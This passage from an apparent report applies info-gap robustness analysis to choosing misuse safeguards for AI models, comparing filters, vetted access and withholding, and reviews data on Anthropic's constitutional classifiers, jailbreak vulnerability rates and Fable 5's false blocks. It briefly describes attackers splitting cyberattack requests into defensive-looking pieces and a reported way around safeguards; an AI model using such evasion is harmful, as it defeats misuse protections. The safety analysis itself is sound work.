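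Even a long exercise can miss many weaknesses. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) point out in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* that no procedure before release can ensure that testers find every weakness. For example, a jailbreak technique came to light soon after Fable 5's launch.

Past forecasting errors are another guide. OpenAI's forecasts of how often new models would misbehave were usually off by no more than a factor of about five. An error of that size would put the narrow filter's miss rate at 5%, the top of the range at *h* = 1. The worst error, a factor of about 21, would put it at 21%, which the range doesn't reach until *h* = 5. Miss rates can also differ widely without any attacker, as Fable 5.1's did by almost five points between the developer interface and the website.

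A new kind of measure has no such record, which is a reason to give it a larger scale but doesn't determine how large that scale should be. The developer should publish each scale with the evidence for it, so that a critic who thinks the narrow filter should have a scale of 8 points instead of 4 can redo the analysis.

### Three kinds of ignorance

The simplest kind of ignorance is not knowing the true rate of a known misuse. Testers may have measured a 1% miss rate for requests to write a familiar type of malicious program when the true rate is 3%. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more accurate, and in the example a horizon of 0.5 already covers the error.

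Attackers can also change their methods within a known hazard class. People who want to break into computer networks may start splitting the job into requests that each look defensive, as Anthropic's contractors did in their tests. This still changes only the miss rate, so a large enough horizon covers it, but the old test results give little idea of how large it must be. Drawing on the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper, Ben-Haim gives a general argument for why such changes can't be predicted. What people know influences how they behave, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, so nobody can fully model tomorrow's behaviour. Attackers also look for whichever change helps them most.

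Finally, there may be a class of hazard that nobody has thought of. Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*. They count a person as aware of a possibility if that person could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Limited awareness therefore includes dangers that nobody yet has the concepts to describe, as well as familiar ones that someone forgot to consider.

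Their main example is a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that might eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus she wants to get rid of. She considers two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't. It doesn't occur to her that the moth might eat native plants instead and become a pest itself. In Australia in the 1920s, the moth did eradicate the cactus, but some other introductions of this kind turned out badly. However carefully she estimates the chance that the moth will eat the cactus, her estimate doesn't cover the danger to native plants.

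### What an unbounded horizon leaves out

Info-gap models set no upper limit on *h*, but increasing *h* only adds values of the variables that the analyst has chosen, so even a very large horizon can leave out some surprises. In the example, the only uncertain variable is the miss rate. At *h* = 24.75, the narrow filter's set contains every miss rate from zero to 100%, and larger horizons add nothing. Ben-Haim observes the same thing in a puzzle about an uncertain probability and calls this point "an upper limit of meaningful values".

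With a miss rate of 100%, all 1,000 harmful attempts succeed and the narrow filter's loss is 1,002,000 units a month, the largest possible at any horizon. But if the number of attempts rose to 10,000 and half of them succeeded, there would be 5,000 misuses, five times the maximum in the uncertainty model. The developer can fix this by treating the number of attempts as uncertain too, because it already knows that the number could change.

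The formula can't account for a hazard class that isn't on its list. Suppose the list covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, but nobody has thought of fraud. A request for help writing a convincing letter from a bank then counts as one of the million harmless requests. If the filter lets it through, the formula records no miss, and if the filter stops it, the formula records a false block. The harm from fraud is missing at every horizon of uncertainty, because changing the miss rate for the listed hazards doesn't add it to the loss.

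The formal definition of "unbounded" has the same restriction. The 1999 paper first fixes a space of possible values, then calls a model unbounded if its sets eventually contain any ball in that space, however large. The space is much richer when it contains functions instead of single numbers. For example, the removal rate in the river can vary in any way with position, time and the other factors in the formula, but it still can't depend on a factor the formula omits.

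The analyst could account for unlisted hazards by choosing a broader variable. An engineer who models the force on a building needn't list everything that might shake it, because an earthquake and an explosion both act through that force. Similarly, a developer could make the total monthly harm under each option the uncertain quantity, which would include harm from any new hazard class. But testers can't measure harm from hazards they have never considered, so both the estimate and its scale would be guesses. The report later adds a missing hazard class to the example to examine how much it can change a ranking.

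Ben-Haim's account of deep uncertainty includes this type of surprise. The lecture slides describe it as having an "unknown event space" and mention the discoveries of America and of nuclear fission. An info-gap model can represent the effects of such a discovery only if those effects act through a variable the analyst has already included.

### Theories of growing awareness

Economists and philosophers have studied what a rational person should do when the list of possibilities may be incomplete. In standard Bayesian theory, learning rules possibilities out. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes the opposite, in which people discover actions, consequences or links between them that they had not imagined. In one of its examples, doctors during the French attempt to build the Panama Canal stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that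 the mosquitoes breeding in the water carried yellow fever.

Karni and Vierø construct the possible states of the world from the actions and consequences that a person knows about. A state specifies which consequence each action would have, so two actions and two consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Under their axioms, the old states keep their relative probabilities when new ones appear. Suppose a developer thought that the next serious misuse had a 75% chance of being a cyberattack and a 25% chance of being biological. If it then learned about fraud and gave it 20%, the other two would fall to 60% and 20%, and a cyberattack would still be three times as likely as a biological misuse.

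The rule doesn't supply the 20%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply a person's starting probabilities either. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* describes the rule as only partially identifying the revised probabilities. The rule may also be too strict. News of widespread fraud could suggest that most attackers want money, which would make cyberattacks more likely relative to biological ones. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, argues that rationality leaves people considerable freedom in how they revise their beliefs in such cases.

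Chambers and Hayashi (2018) proved in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on the theory, that the theory lets the ranking of actions reverse arbitrarily when a new consequence appears, even if an outside observer knows exactly how the person ranks the consequences. The theory can help a developer revise its beliefs after discovering a hazard, but it does not guarantee that the measure the developer has already chosen will still be the best.

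*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) deals with the situation before the discovery. It adds a consequence, "none of the above", to the list and gives it a probability and a utility (a number for how good or bad the person considers it). The probability can differ between actions. The paper compares a medication that doctors have used for some time with a newly approved one that did better in tests but may have unforeseen side effects.

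As an invented example, let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose the old medication works 60% of the time. The new one has a 5% chance of an unforeseen effect and otherwise works 70% of the time. Its expected value is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, plus 0.05 times the utility of the unforeseen effect. The new medication is better unless that utility is below −1.3, which would mean the patient expects the effect to be considerably worse than a failed treatment. If the chance of an unforeseen effect is 20%, the new medication's expected value is 0.56 plus 0.2 times the utility, so the old one is better even if the unforeseen effect is no worse than failure.

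A developer could use this to express a suspicion that some options are more exposed to unlisted hazards than others. Both filters screen requests by subject, so they stop an unforeseen misuse only if it resembles something on the list. Vetted access may keep out someone with bad intentions whatever misuse they plan, because it screens people rather than requests. The scales in the example don't reflect this difference, because they cover only the miss rate for known hazards.

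The approach requires assigning a probability and a utility to something nobody can describe, and two careful people could choose very different numbers. Philosophers also disagree about whether a catch-all such as "none of the above" is a legitimate object of belief. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* reports that many regard such propositions as defective and conclude that Bayesian theory needs amending, but its author, de Canson, rejects that conclusion.

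Steele and Stefánsson offer a way to judge how strong the suspicion should be. People can't predict what they will become aware of, but they learn to recognize situations in which they are likely to have overlooked something. New technologies are one such situation. They give the example of proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, whose global consequences even supporters admit they can't fully predict. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a person can anticipate a growth in awareness within something close to standard Bayesian theory, even though that growth may radically change the person's beliefs.

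A developer could record when it added each hazard class to its list and whether anyone had thought of that class before the model's release. If it added several classes only after earlier releases, it has reason to expect the same again. A long run without additions is weaker evidence, because it could also mean that nobody was looking. Each discovery also doesn't necessarily leave fewer to come. Karni and Vierø note that explorers who mapped a new region left less of the Earth unknown, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up questions that nobody could ask before.

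## Step three: compute and read the robustness curves

The developer now has a formula for the loss and a range of possible miss rates for each horizon of uncertainty. For each option, it can find the worst loss in each range and the horizon at which that loss passes the critical value. Plotting this horizon for every possible critical value gives the option's robustness curve.

### From the worst loss to a formula

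Write *L*(*q*, *u*) for the loss from option *q* when the true miss rate is *u*, and *C* for the critical loss. For losses, where less is better, Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, defines robustness as

ĥ(*q*, *C*) = max { *h* : [ max *L*(*q*, *u*) over all *u* in U(*h*) ] ≤ *C* }

The inner maximum is the worst loss at a given horizon, and the outer maximum is the largest horizon at which that loss is still acceptable. An option that breaks the requirement even when the estimate is right has zero robustness by convention. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* describes the formula as a simple instance of maximin, Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad.

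In the invented example, a higher miss rate always means a higher loss, so the worst case is at the top of the range. If the estimate is *ũ* and the scale is *s*, the top of the range is *ũ* + *hs*, and

worst loss = (harmful attempts × (*ũ* + *hs*) × cost of a misuse) + loss to harmless users

The part without *h* is the nominal loss, which leaves

worst loss = nominal loss + (harmful attempts × *s* × cost of a misuse) × *h*

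The product in brackets is the growth of the loss per unit of *h*. Setting the worst loss equal to the critical loss and solving for *h* gives

robustness = (critical loss − nominal loss) ÷ growth of loss per unit of *h*

or zero if the result is negative. For the narrow filter, the growth is 1,000 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 40,000, so its worst loss is 12,000 + 40,000*h*. The worst loss is 17,000 + 10,000*h* for the wide filter and 40,500 + 2,000*h* for vetted access. For withholding the model it is 60,000 at every horizon.

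Finding the worst case can be much harder than this. In *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, Harp and Vesselinov (2018) asked how much of a chemical spill to dig out of the soil above an aquifer without knowing how fast the rest would seep down. Their uncertain quantity was the rate of seepage over time, with an energy-bound model around the best guess. They needed a mathematical inequality to find the most damaging seepage history. Their formula still has the same form: the legal concentration limit minus the predicted concentration, divided by a growth term.

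### The robustness of the four options

| Critical loss | Narrow filter | Wide filter | Vetted access | Withhold the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 25,000 | 0.325 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.95 | 3.3 | 4.75 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 9.75 | unlimited |

These figures are easier to judge as miss rates. At a critical loss of 25,000, the narrow filter meets the requirement if its true miss rate is at most 2.3%, and its estimated rate is 1%. The wide filter meets it if its true miss rate is at most 1%, and its estimated rate is 0.2%.

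A zero in the table can mean that an option just meets the requirement if the estimate is right, or that it can't meet the requirement at any miss rate. The narrow filter just meets a requirement of 12,000. Vetted access can't meet a requirement of 25,000, because harmless users lose 40,000 units even in a month with no misuse.

The wide filter is the most robust option at 25,000, but whether it is robust enough is what Ben-Haim (2010) calls a value judgment. The evidence behind the scales can inform that judgment. Suppose a horizon of 1 is the rise in the miss rate that the company's own red team achieved. Attackers who did as well would push the wide filter's miss rate to 1.2% and its loss to 27,000, so even the most robust option would break the requirement. The wide filter can withstand a fivefold error in its estimate, but no more, and that is about the largest error that was usual in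 OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour. The narrow filter can withstand only a 2.3-fold error.

The formula gives straight lines because only the miss rate is uncertain. If the number of harmful attempts could also exceed its estimate by a fraction *h*, the two errors would multiply, and the narrow filter's worst loss would be 2,000 + 10,000(1 + *h*)(1 + 4*h*). Robustness at 25,000 would then fall from 0.325 to about 0.22 for the narrow filter and from 0.8 to about 0.48 for the wide filter, which would still rank first.

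### No robustness at the predicted loss

If the loss must not exceed 12,000, the loss predicted for the narrow filter, that filter has no robustness, because any miss rate above 1% would push the loss over the limit. The wide filter likewise has no robustness at its predicted loss of 17,000, and neither does vetted access at 40,500. Ben-Haim (2016), in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, calls this property zeroing and concludes that predictions are not a good basis for choosing a design when the models behind them may be badly wrong.

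Zeroing alone is a weak argument against the narrow filter. It follows from the definition of robustness, so it would hold even if the estimate were perfect, and it applies equally to the wide filter at its own predicted loss. Withholding the model is an exception, although Ben-Haim describes zeroing as universal. Withholding has unlimited robustness at its predicted loss of 60,000, because nothing in the example can make that loss larger.

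The stronger argument is that the options gain robustness at different rates as the developer accepts a worse result than predicted. To gain 0.1 of robustness, the developer has to raise the critical loss by 4,000 units with the narrow filter, by 1,000 with the wide filter and by 200 with vetted access. The only other ways to make an option more robust are to change it or learn more about it. According to Ben-Haim's lecture notes, people sometimes call this trade-off between robustness and critical loss the pessimist's theorem.

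Ben-Haim describes the slope of the curve as the cost of robustness, because a designer gives up some quality of outcome in exchange for tolerance. Here, though, the developer gives up only a guarantee. Raising the critical loss from 18,000 to 25,000 doesn't change any filter, and if the estimate is right, the narrow filter still loses 12,000 a month. The price of robustness is the increase in nominal loss when the developer switches to a different option. On the best estimate, switching from the narrow filter to the wide one adds 13,000 units a month to harmless users' losses and reduces the loss from misuse by 8,000, so the price is 5,000.

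### Where the curves cross

The narrow filter has a lower nominal loss, but its worst loss grows faster with *h*. The two filters have the same worst loss when 12,000 + 40,000*h* = 17,000 + 10,000*h*, which gives *h* = 1/6 and a loss of about 18,667. At that horizon, the miss rate has risen to about 1.67% for the narrow filter and about 0.37% for the wide one. The narrow filter is more robust if the critical loss is below 18,667, and the wide filter is more robust if it is above. Ben-Haim calls this a preference reversal. Nominal losses alone would favor the narrow filter in both cases.

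Curves cross when the option with the better prediction is also the more uncertain one, as in an innovation dilemma. They would not cross if the narrow filter's scale were 1 percentage point, the same as the wide filter's. The narrow filter's worst loss would then be 5,000 units lower at every horizon, and it would be the more robust filter for any requirement.

Ben-Haim gives the example of a hole drilled in a metal plate. Stress concentrates at the edge of the hole, and a higher concentration factor is worse. An unpolished hole should be almost perfectly round, with a predicted factor of 2.0, but drilling can leave small, unpredictable blemishes. Polishing removes them but makes the hole slightly less round, which raises the predicted factor to 2.9. The robustness curves for the two options cross at a factor of 3.3. An engineer who can accept a higher factor than that should polish the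 hole, and otherwise should leave it unpolished.

*Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) compared three ways of protecting a Sumatran rhino population by its chance of surviving for 30 years. On the best estimates, captive breeding gave a chance of 19.5%, a new reserve 14% and moving the animals 9.5%. The researchers then allowed every probability to be wrong by the same fraction. Once that fraction reached about 15%, the new reserve had the highest worst-case chance of survival. A manager who insisted on a chance of at least 12% would therefore choose captive breeding, although that choice tolerates little error. If 7% were enough, the manager would choose the reserve, which meets that requirement even if all the inputs are wrong by about 34%.

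An analysis published in 1987 had recommended captive breeding for the rhino. Captive breeding failed to increase numbers, and catching wild rhinos substantially harmed some populations. The case is only limited evidence for favoring robust options, because Regan and colleagues chose their figures for illustration and list wrong estimates as only one of five possible reasons for the failure. Another is that the analysis left out something relevant, which robustness to errors in the listed probabilities would not have fixed.

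### How much the requirement decides

Each of the four options is the most robust for some critical loss:

| Critical loss | Most robust option | Its robustness over this range |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 to 18,667 | Narrow filter | 0 to 0.17 |
| 18,667 to 46,375 | Wide filter | 0.17 to 2.94 |
| 46,375 to just under 60,000 | Vetted access | 2.94 to 9.75 |
| 60,000 or more | Withhold the model | unlimited |

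The critical loss alone can therefore determine the choice. Ben-Haim accepts this in the lecture notes, where he points out that the ranking can change with the required performance, so the theory is a tool for exploring the options and does not identify a unique rational decision.

The change at 60,000 is the most abrupt. At a critical loss of 59,999 units, withholding the model has no robustness and vetted access ranks first, but at 60,000 withholding has unlimited robustness and ranks first instead. An option's robustness becomes unlimited once the critical loss reaches the most that the option can lose. For the narrow filter, that is 1,002,000 units, its loss if every harmful attempt succeeds. Withholding can never lose more than its nominal loss of 60,000, so its robustness goes directly from zero to unlimited.

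The chemical spill case is similar. Digging out 6% of the contaminant keeps the water within the legal limit only if the estimated seepage is wrong by less than 1%. Digging out half allows an error of about 39%. As the share approaches 100%, robustness grows without limit, but "at a potentially unjustifiable cost", as Harp and Vesselinov write. An analyst who sought only the greatest robustness would always dig up everything, just as a developer with a lax enough requirement would never release a model.

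The case for withholding also depends on the assumption that its loss is known exactly, but the company can't be sure what its users would lose without the new model. Suppose the loss to harmless users could be 10% higher than estimated for each unit of *h*, both under vetted access and under withholding. The worst loss would then be 40,500 + 6,000*h* for vetted access and 60,000 + 6,000*h* for withholding. These lines are parallel, so this small change in what counts as uncertain would stop withholding from overtaking vetted access in robustness at critical losses near 60,000 or at 100,000.

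With the separate limits used earlier (5 successful misuses and 20,000 units of loss a month), only the wide filter has any robustness. It reaches both limits at *h* = 0.3.

Regan and colleagues say there is no need to fix the critical value in advance, since the curves show the result for every value. This helps people with different requirements discuss a decision. For example, a patient group and a security official can see that they disagree about the filter only because one would accept a loss of 30,000 and the other 18,000. But seeing every value also makes it easier to pick one that suits a favourite option, so the developer should still publish the value it wrote down before the tests.

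The curves can also help a developer choose its loss limit. It can start from the error it wants to withstand, which Ben-Haim calls demanded robustness, and read off the loss it would have to accept. To withstand an error of *h* = 1, it would have to accept a loss of 52,000 with the narrow filter, 27,000 with the wide filter or 42,500 with vetted access. No option can therefore guarantee a limit of 25,000 against attackers as good as the developer's own red team. A developer considering that limit would have to raise it, improve a filter or accept that the limit isn't guaranteed against such attackers.

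### How much the scales decide

At 25,000, the narrow filter's miss rate can rise by 1.3 percentage points before it breaks the requirement, while the wide filter's can rise by only 0.8. The wide filter ranks first only because its scale is a quarter of the narrow filter's.

The ranking of the two filters depends on the ratio between their scales. At 25,000, the wide filter is more robust if the narrow filter's scale is more than 1.625 times the wide filter's (1.3 divided by 0.8). With the narrow filter's scale fixed at 4 points, the ranking therefore reverses if the wide filter's scale exceeds about 2.5 points. The evidence for the scales in the example is rough, but it puts the ratio well above 1.625. The ratio was 4 in the red-team exercise and almost 5 when the scales came from the size of the tests, and it is exactly 5 if errors grow in proportion to the estimates. To reverse the ranking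 at 25,000, the wide filter's scale would have to be more than twice as large, relative to the narrow filter's, as any of these ratios implies.

The ranking depends more on the nominal losses when the requirement is strict, and almost entirely on the scales when it is lax. At 18,000, the wide filter would come first only if the narrow filter's scale were more than 6 times as large as the wide filter's, and none of the three sources supports a ratio that high. At 50,000, a ratio of 1.15 is enough for the wide filter to beat the narrow one. Vetted access leads at that level, but by less than it seems, because it falls behind the wide filter if its scale is above about 0.29 points instead of 0.2. With a single miss in 2,000 test attempts, the estimated scale would already be 0.23.

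The developer can test the estimates in the same way. In his answers to common questions, Ben-Haim concedes that a different best guess will usually change the decision, but he adds that the analysis measures how wrong the guess can be and doesn't assume it is right. In the example, the wide filter is no longer the more robust option at 25,000 if its estimated miss rate is above about 0.68% instead of 0.2%. Better test results alone can't make the narrow filter more robust than the wide one, because even with an estimate of zero and the same scale, its robustness would be 0.575. The company would also have to show that the narrow filter is less fragile than it thought, for example if the filter held up better under the same number of hours of red teaming.

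### Opportuneness

Estimates can also be wrong in the developer's favour. Opportuneness is the smallest horizon of uncertainty at which an option could achieve a hoped-for result, better than the one the decision maker requires:

β̂(*q*, *W*) = min { *h* : [ min *L*(*q*, *u*) over all *u* in U(*h*) ] ≤ *W* }

where *W* is the hoped-for loss. A small value is good, because it means that a small error in the right direction would be enough. Robustness guarantees the required result at every point in the range, whereas opportuneness needs only one point where the hoped-for result happens.

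Suppose the company hopes for a loss of 10,000. The narrow filter's best loss at horizon *h* is 12,000 − 40,000*h*, which falls to 10,000 at *h* = 0.05, when the miss rate is 0.8%. The wide filter's loss can never fall that low, so by Ben-Haim's convention its opportuneness is infinite.

Moving from the narrow filter to the wide one therefore increases robustness at 25,000 but rules out the hoped-for result. Ben-Haim calls robustness and opportuneness antagonistic when improving one worsens the other, and sympathetic when both improve together. In the groundwater case they are sympathetic, because digging out more of the contaminant makes both the legal limit and a stricter health target easier to meet. Here they are antagonistic, because the wide filter reduces the loss from misuse but blocks more harmless requests. Even if every harmful attempt failed, harmless users would still lose 15,000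 units a month under the wide filter.

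## What robustness costs in ordinary use

The wide filter makes the model less useful to harmless users every month, but its extra robustness helps only in months when the miss rate is well above its estimate. The developer therefore has to know how much usefulness is lost in the other months.

### The price in the example

The wide filter's nominal loss is 5,000 units a month higher than the narrow filter's 12,000, an increase of 42%. This extra nominal loss from choosing a more robust option is called the price of robustness. The table lists the price of each alternative to the narrow filter and how much robustness it adds or removes.

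| Alternative | Price | Change in robustness at a critical loss of 18,000 | At 25,000 | At 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide filter | 5,000 (42%) | −0.05 | +0.475 | +2.35 |
| Vetted access | 28,500 (238%) | −0.15 | −0.325 | +3.8 |
| Withhold the model | 48,000 (400%) | −0.15 | −0.325 | −0.95 |

Spending more doesn't always increase robustness. With a critical loss of 18,000, a company that switches to the wide filter pays 5,000 units a month and becomes less robust. With a critical loss of 50,000, the cost per unit of robustness gained is about 2,100 units for the same switch and about 16,200 for moving from the wide filter to vetted access.

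The 42% sounds large because it is a share of a small number. Over a million harmless requests, 5,000 units is equivalent to one extra block per 200 requests.

The price of robustness, 5,000 units, is also a net figure. It is the 13,000 extra units that harmless users lose minus the 8,000 saved on misuse. Developers publish measurements of what users lose but hardly ever put a value on the misuse that a safeguard prevents. The real figures below therefore correspond to the 13,000, not the 5,000, and they overstate the price of robustness wherever a safeguard prevents misuse that the developer already expected.

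### Bertsimas and Sim's version

The phrase became common after Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim published *The Price of Robustness* (2004), a paper about linear optimization. In linear optimization, a planner chooses quantities that give the best total result within certain limits, such as the most valuable load a truck can carry. The planner may know the weights of the items only roughly. Allen Soyster's 1973 approach assumed that every weight would take its worst possible value at once, which would keep the truck within its limit but leave a lot of its capacity unused.

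Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose how much protection to buy. Each item *i* has an estimated weight *wᵢ* and a largest possible error *δᵢ*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the item goes on the truck and 0 if it doesn't. The planner picks a protection level Γ (gamma) and requires that

Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + (the sum of the Γ largest errors *δᵢ* among the loaded items) ≤ weight limit

The load then stays within the limit even if any Γ of the items have their maximum possible weight. Setting Γ to zero gives no protection against errors in the estimates, and setting it to the number of items gives Soyster's full protection.

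One of their experiments had 200 items, each of which could be up to 10% heavier or lighter than estimated. Full protection reduced the value of the load by 5.5%. With a Γ of about 37, the value fell by only 1.54%, and the probability of exceeding the weight limit was at most 0.57%. Partial protection works well because some items are heavier than estimated and others lighter, so most of the errors cancel out. The 0.57% bound depends on the errors being independent and equally likely to go either way.

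Γ and the horizon of uncertainty *h* both measure caution. Γ is the number of quantities that go wrong, each within a range whose ends the planner knows. At the maximum Γ, the plan is safe against everything the planner considers possible. The horizon *h* is the width of the range, and it has no upper limit. The planner chooses Γ first and then finds the best plan, while an info-gap analyst fixes the required result and calculates *h*.

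A developer with filters for 20 hazard classes could set Γ to 3 to prepare for the failure of any three. It would need to know each filter's worst miss rate, but it lacks that information. It also couldn't rely on errors cancelling out, because one jailbreak may defeat several filters at once.

### What the first classifiers cost

A filter can withstand attacks and still refuse too many requests to be useful. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Anthropic's researchers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), describes a prototype meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It consisted of classifiers trained on artificial examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attacks, but the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic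 on the company's website.

An improved version refused about 1.74%. Another version, covering only chemical weapons, refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model on its own.

These costs are now history. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems:

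| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| A probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

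The probe in the last system is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity as it writes. It adds almost no computation because the main model produces this activity anyway. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier for further checking. If the previous generation added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as the chemical-weapons version did, the new system adds less than 1%.

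In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the previous generation to 0.05%. They also contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look larger. The last system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, in exchange for needing much less computation. All these rates include correct refusals, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic that the systems blocked by mistake.

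The evidence for better robustness is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the last system in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, we would expect about four, but there would still be roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming the attempts were independent.

### Broader safeguards on Fable 5

The classifiers in these papers screen for help with a few kinds of weapons, but Fable 5's safeguards cover much more. According to Anthropic's launch announcement of June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, they acted on requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training a competing model on Fable 5's answers). Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal, and they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

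This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests. If each request had a 0.25% chance of triggering the safeguards, independently of the others, about 5% of sessions with 20 requests would be affected. The difference can be much larger for long tasks. When Anthropic had Fable 5.1 rebuild whole computer programs in the ProgramBench test, a weaker model took over in 72% of the attempts but handled less than 1% of the steps. Quoting only the first figure would make the safeguards look much more disruptive than quoting only the second.

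How much users lose also depends on whether a weaker model answers after a block. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. On these questions, a user who gets the weaker model's answer loses much less than one who gets no answer. Developers who used Fable 5 through its programming interface got only the refusal unless they had switched on the fallback to the weaker model.

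In the invented example, each block adds 1 unit of loss. If a fallback halved that, the nominal loss would be 11,000 for the narrow filter and 9,500 for the wide one. The wide filter would then be better even on the best estimate, so choosing it for robustness would not increase the nominal loss. The two filters have equal nominal losses when each block adds about 0.62 units. A company can therefore reduce the nominal loss from a strict filter by improving what blocked users get instead.

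The burden of Fable 5's safeguards on ordinary users rose before it fell. When Anthropic restored access on July 1 after a short suspension, it had added a classifier to counter a newly reported way around the safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that this classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities and produce the same attack demonstration that Fable 5 had in the report. The classifier therefore prevented little misuse that people couldn't already commit with other tools, so nearly all of what users lost to it counts as a cost of robustness. Any benefit came from protection against more dangerous uses of the same technique.

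Later updates had the opposite effect. In August, the retrained biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. In September, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false blocks by the company's count, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). Neither percentage shows how many false blocks remain. Some of the September improvement may also come from a change of policy, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Allowing a kind of request that was previously blocked can reduce false blocks without making the classifier more accurate.

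Some drawbacks of safety measures don't appear in any of these rates. With Fable 5, the company began keeping all users' requests and answers for 30 days to investigate attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because the company would have kept the foundation's private questions.

### The same model with and without safeguards

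Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so any difference in their scores comes from the safeguards or from chance. Anthropic tested both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The previous pair had scored 45% and 42%.

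The tasks include computational biology, physics simulation, mathematical proofs and making graphics chips run faster. As paddo points out, none of these is cybersecurity. In a footnote to its launch page, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. The wording implies that the test used older safeguards, so the gap may be smaller with newer ones.

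The 5.1-point gap is uncertain because each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. If the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of 2.3 to 2.8 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to about 10 points.

The gap also combines two quantities:

gap = share of attempts affected × average fall in the success rate on those attempts

The safeguards could have produced a gap of 5.1 points by lowering the success rate by 51 points on 10% of attempts, or by about 10 points on half of them. In June, according to a summary of Anthropic's system card by the agency Digital Applied (2026), 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench switched to the weaker model. If the same share of Fable 5.1's attempts switched, the gap would mean that the success rate on those attempts fell by about 24 points.

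The comparison is good evidence that safeguards against cyberattacks can spoil unrelated technical work. It doesn't show how often ordinary users set such tasks, or how much a failure matters to someone who can reword the request or finish the job by hand. It also leaves out the misuse that the safeguards prevented, so it can't show whether they were worth having.

The safeguards probably reduce performance less in everyday office work. On Toolathlon, a test with 108 tasks such as data analysis and handling online orders, Fable 5.1 switched to the weaker model in 11 of 324 attempts. The safeguards ended another four attempts, which counted as failures. Even if all four would otherwise have succeeded, ending them lowered the score, which was 77.8%, by only 1.2 points.

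### A looser threshold or a better classifier

A developer can reduce false blocks by raising the score at which a filter acts. The filter still ranks requests in the same order, so it stops fewer harmless ones but lets more harmful ones through. Sharma and colleagues found the best point on this trade-off by trying many combinations of thresholds, discarding those that refused too many ordinary requests, and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks.

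A better classifier improves the trade-off itself because it separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately. To show this, researchers have to hold one error rate fixed and compare the other. Cunningham and colleagues did so when they replaced the previous generation of classifier with one that reads the question and answer together. They set both to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half as many per attempt. But the new system used 50% more computing, so a developer short of computing power might still have preferred the old one.

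The standard tests in Anthropic's system card, run with the separate filters switched off, show both kinds of change in the model's own refusals. On the company's website, Fable 5.1 had a better trade-off than Fable 5. It refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.59% for Fable 5, and their miss rates were practically the same, at about 0.5%. The website's standing instructions act more like a stricter threshold. Without them, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests but had a miss rate of 5.3%.

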